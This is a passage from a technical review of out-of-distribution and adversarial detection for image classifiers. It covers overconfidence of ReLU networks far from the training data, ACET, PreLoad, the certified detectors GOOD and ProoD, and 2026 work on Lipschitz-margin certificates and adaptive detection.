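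Dividing the logits by a temperature, as ODIN does, only raises the value of a at which the effect appears. At a temperature of 1,000, the probability does not reach 0.99995 until a = 10,000. The theorem shows that a score fails on these inputs if it treats high confidence as a sign of familiarity. Hein and colleagues conclude that no method working on the classifier's outputs can recognize the inputs as unfamiliar, which is too strong. At a = 1,000 the logits are 2,000 and 1,000, and a detector could flag them for exceeding the usual range.

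Radial basis function networks behave differently. Each logit is a weighted sum of terms, and each term shrinks as the input moves away from a particular training example. Far from all the examples, the logits are close to zero, so every class gets about the same probability.

The theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range, here 0 to 1. Hein and colleagues measured how far they had to scale random noise before an ordinary network was 99.9% confident about it. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for the house numbers of SVHN. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images, but when the researchers clipped the values to the allowed range, at least 98.7% of the results still got a confidence above 95% on each of four datasets. Ordinary networks can therefore be very confident about noise within the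 range too, although the theorem doesn't prove this.

### Training for low confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues proposed a training method, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), that lowers confidence on noise and on everything close to it. For familiar images x with labels y and noise images n, it minimizes:

average of −log p_y(x) + λ · average of max over n′ of log( max over k of pₖ(n′) )

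The inner maximum covers every n′ within 0.3 of the noise image n in the L∞ norm, and 40 steps of PGD approximate it. Half of each training batch is noise, made by either shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing random values, then blurring the result and restoring its contrast. A simpler version called CEDA leaves out the inner maximum and lowers confidence only on the noise images themselves.

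The table gives the AUROC of MSP, in percent, for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Images to detect | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 82.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 3.5 | 3.2 | 99.9 |
| House numbers | 85.0 | 97.8 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 85.2 |
| Adversarial images | 3.4 | 1.4 | 51.2 |

CEDA detected noise but failed once an attacker altered it, as outlier exposure did in Chen and colleagues' later tests. ACET resisted that attack without reducing classification accuracy, with an error of 8.4% compared with 8.9% for ordinary training. Training on noise did not help detect CIFAR-100 images, which resemble the training images. On adversarial images, ACET raised the AUROC from far below chance to about chance.

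The theorem still applies to a network trained with ACET, because it is still a ReLU network. With ACET, the median scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

### An extra class that wins far away

Changing the network's design can remove the problem altogether. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, built estimates of the density of familiar and unfamiliar data into the classifier, so that its confidence falls far from the training images. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, got a similar guarantee without a density model. Their method, PreLoad, adds one class for unfamiliar inputs, with a logit that depends on the squares of the features f₁ to f_m:

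z_extra(x) = w₁ · f₁(x)² + … + w_m · f_m(x)² + b

All the weights w must be positive. Far from the training data, the ordinary logits grow in proportion to the features, while the extra logit grows with their squares and eventually exceeds them. Suppose the ordinary logits are again 2a and a, and the extra logit is 0.1a². At a = 10 the three logits are 20, 10 and 10, and the network still gives the first class almost all the probability. At a = 20 the logits of the first class and the extra class are both 40. At a = 30 the extra class has a logit of 90, and the first class has 60.

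The proof therefore establishes what happens eventually but not how soon. An extra class with an ordinary logit has no such guarantee, because its logit may grow more slowly than another class's. Rashid and colleagues point out that logits stay bounded in networks with layer normalization, which rescales activations to a standard size and is common in transformers, so these networks don't need the remedy.

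PreLoad trains the extra class on 300,000 varied web images. On random inputs scaled by 10,000, its FPR95, here the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted, was 0% on all five datasets, while outlier exposure's was 100% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ordinary OOD images, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the average FPR95 was 51.1% for a standard network, 11.7% for outlier exposure, 6.0% for PreLoad and 5.7% for an extra class without the squares. The squares provide the guarantee, but the improvement on real images seems to come from training a class on outliers.

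### Bounding confidence around an unfamiliar image

These theorems cover inputs far outside the range of real photographs. An attacker is more likely to take a picture of an unknown class and change it slightly. To rule out every such attack up to a given size of change, a defender needs an upper limit on the classifier's confidence over all images within that distance of the original.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, compute this limit with interval bound propagation. It begins with the range each pixel value can take, x − ε to x + ε, and works out the range of every activation, layer by layer. If one input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, then twice the first minus the second lies between 2 · 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 · 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. At the last layer, this gives an upper limit D_kl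 on how far the logit of class k can exceed that of class l, and from these limits:

confidence ≤ max over k of 1 / ( exp(−D_k1) + … + exp(−D_kK) )

With ten classes, if no class can lead any other by more than 1, the confidence can't exceed 23% anywhere in the neighbourhood.

The limits are always valid but can be much too loose. Suppose two units copy the same value, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the method treats the units as independent and gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up from layer to layer, so Bitterwolf and colleagues use fairly shallow networks and train them to keep the limits small on sample outliers. They call this approach GOOD.

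The results use two versions of the AUROC. The guaranteed AUROC uses the highest confidence that the limits allow for each OOD image, so no attack within the budget can lower the detector's AUROC below it. The attacked AUROC uses the highest confidence that an actual attack found, and the worst-case AUROC lies between the two.

With house numbers as the familiar data and a budget of 0.03, the guaranteed AUROC was at least 97.3% on all four OOD sets in the main comparison, and the classifier's accuracy was 96.3%. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the guaranteed AUROC was 54.2%, even though the budget was only 0.01. The AUROC without an attack was 70.0%, compared with 84.3% for an ordinary network. Bitterwolf and colleagues explain that the training outliers included pictures of CIFAR-10 classes, so the network learned to be unsure of familiar images too. Enforcing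 the limits only on the easiest 80% of outliers raised the AUROC without an attack to 85.6% but lowered the guaranteed AUROC to 42.3%.

### Certifying a small network instead

The shallow networks also held back the classifier, which reached only about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, therefore split the work between two networks. An ordinary deep classifier gives the class probabilities, and a small convolutional network with only five layers plus pooling, the discriminator, estimates the probability d(x) that the image is familiar. Their method, ProoD, combines them:

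p(y | x) = d(x) · p_classifier(y | x) + (1 − d(x)) / K

If the discriminator gives an image x probability d(x) = 0 of being in-distribution, each of the K classes gets probability 1/K, regardless of the classifier's output. In general, the confidence can't exceed 1/K + (1 − 1/K) · d(x), so bounding it over a neighbourhood of x requires interval bounds only for the discriminator. With ten classes, if d stays below 0.2 throughout the neighbourhood, the confidence stays below 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.2 = 28%.

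The discriminator's last layer has only negative weights. As an input moves away from the training data, the activations reaching this layer normally keep growing, so the layer's output falls and d approaches zero. ProoD therefore also avoids the high confidence far from the training data that Hein and colleagues proved for ordinary ReLU networks.

The table compares the methods using CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN's house numbers as the OOD data, with a budget of 0.01, or about two and a half brightness levels. All figures are percentages. A guaranteed AUROC of 0 means only that no higher value has been proved.

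| Method | Classification accuracy | AUROC, clean | AUROC, guaranteed | AUROC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.0 | 93.8 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.9 | 97.3 | 0 | 0.0 |
| ACET | 93.4 | 99.3 | 0 | 4.6 |
| ATOM | 93.6 | 94.4 | 0 | 24.1 |
| GOOD, easiest 80% | 87.4 | 90.8 | 43.4 | 76.8 |
| ProoD | 95.0 | 98.3 | 53.3 | 54.1 |

ACET and ATOM had looked robust in earlier tests. Bitterwolf and colleagues had measured an AUROC of 88.0% for ACET under attack on the same pair of datasets and at the same budget. The ACET model tested later used a different network and different training outliers, and Meinke and colleagues report that training ACET sometimes produces almost no robustness. But they also found that the developers' own models were much weaker than claimed under several attacks with varied starting points. The output of these networks is often completely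 flat around OOD images, so a gradient attack that starts in a flat region has no direction to follow.

ProoD's result is far more certain, because its guaranteed and attacked AUROC differed by at most 1.4 points on any OOD set. But its guaranteed AUROC of 53.3% is only slightly better than guessing, and the figure fell to 19.7% with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. On the CIFAR-10 task, the discriminator alone had a guaranteed AUROC of 65.6% but a clean AUROC of only 72.6%. The combined model has a lower guarantee in exchange for working well on unaltered images. With larger photographs of animals as the familiar data, ProoD's guaranteed AUROC was 57.5% against flowers and 67.4% against aircraft, and its classification accuracy was 97.3%.

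Meinke and colleagues say that neither ProoD nor any other method could give a useful guarantee for the false positive rate at 95% true positives, so the certificate is of little help to a defender who has to pick a threshold. They also chose not to certify against attacks that make familiar images look unfamiliar. Azizmalayeri and colleagues argued in 2022 that certified defences still couldn't compete with adversarial training against perturbations of 8/255. Adversarially trained detectors do score much higher there, but their scores are measured against existing attacks and, unlike certified figures, could fall if someone improves those attacks.

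### Certificates from 2026

More recent work offers certificates for ordinary adversarial images. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, use the margin between the top two logits. Suppose the logits never change by more than L times the change in the image, both measured in the L2 norm. The number L is a Lipschitz constant. On the clean image, the wrong class doesn't lead the true one. If an attack within the budget ε makes the wrong class win, its lead on the altered image x′ must therefore be small:

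margin(x′) ≤ √2 · L · ε

A detector that rejects every image with a margin this small catches every successful attack within the budget, however the attacker found it. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, it rejects images with margins up to 0.71. For an ordinary network, the values of L that can be proved are so large that the detector would reject almost every image.

Zhang and colleagues report certified detection of all attacks on SortNet, a network whose design keeps L at 1. For ordinary networks, they estimate L separately for each input from how the output changes when the defender perturbs the image. In tests with VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the detectors rejected every adversarial image, and the estimate was high enough to certify 62% to 82% of them. Those percentages apply to the images that particular attacks produced. The certificate doesn't cover images on which the estimate is too low, and an attacker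 could look for such images.

False positives are a bigger problem. At ε = 0.5, which typically changes each pixel value by about two brightness levels, one of the two detectors also rejected 93.6% of clean images on the VGG16. Adversarial training of the classifier reduced this to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. On the transformer ViT-B/16, a detector caught all attacks with only 3.6% false positives, but at a smaller ε of 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the image has the usual 224 × 224 pixels, an attacker at that ε could change about 650 of the 150,528 values by one brightness level each.

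A guarantee can also limit false positives without protecting the detection rate. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes WARDEN, an OOD detector that keeps adapting to the inputs it receives and has a certified limit on false positives. In a stress test, an attacker moved the features of every outlier part of the way towards the nearest familiar example. The average false positive rate fell from 5.8% to 4.5%, consistent with the certificate. The share of outliers detected fell from 61.5% to 21.6% when the attacker moved them a quarter of the way, and to 0.4% at three quarters.
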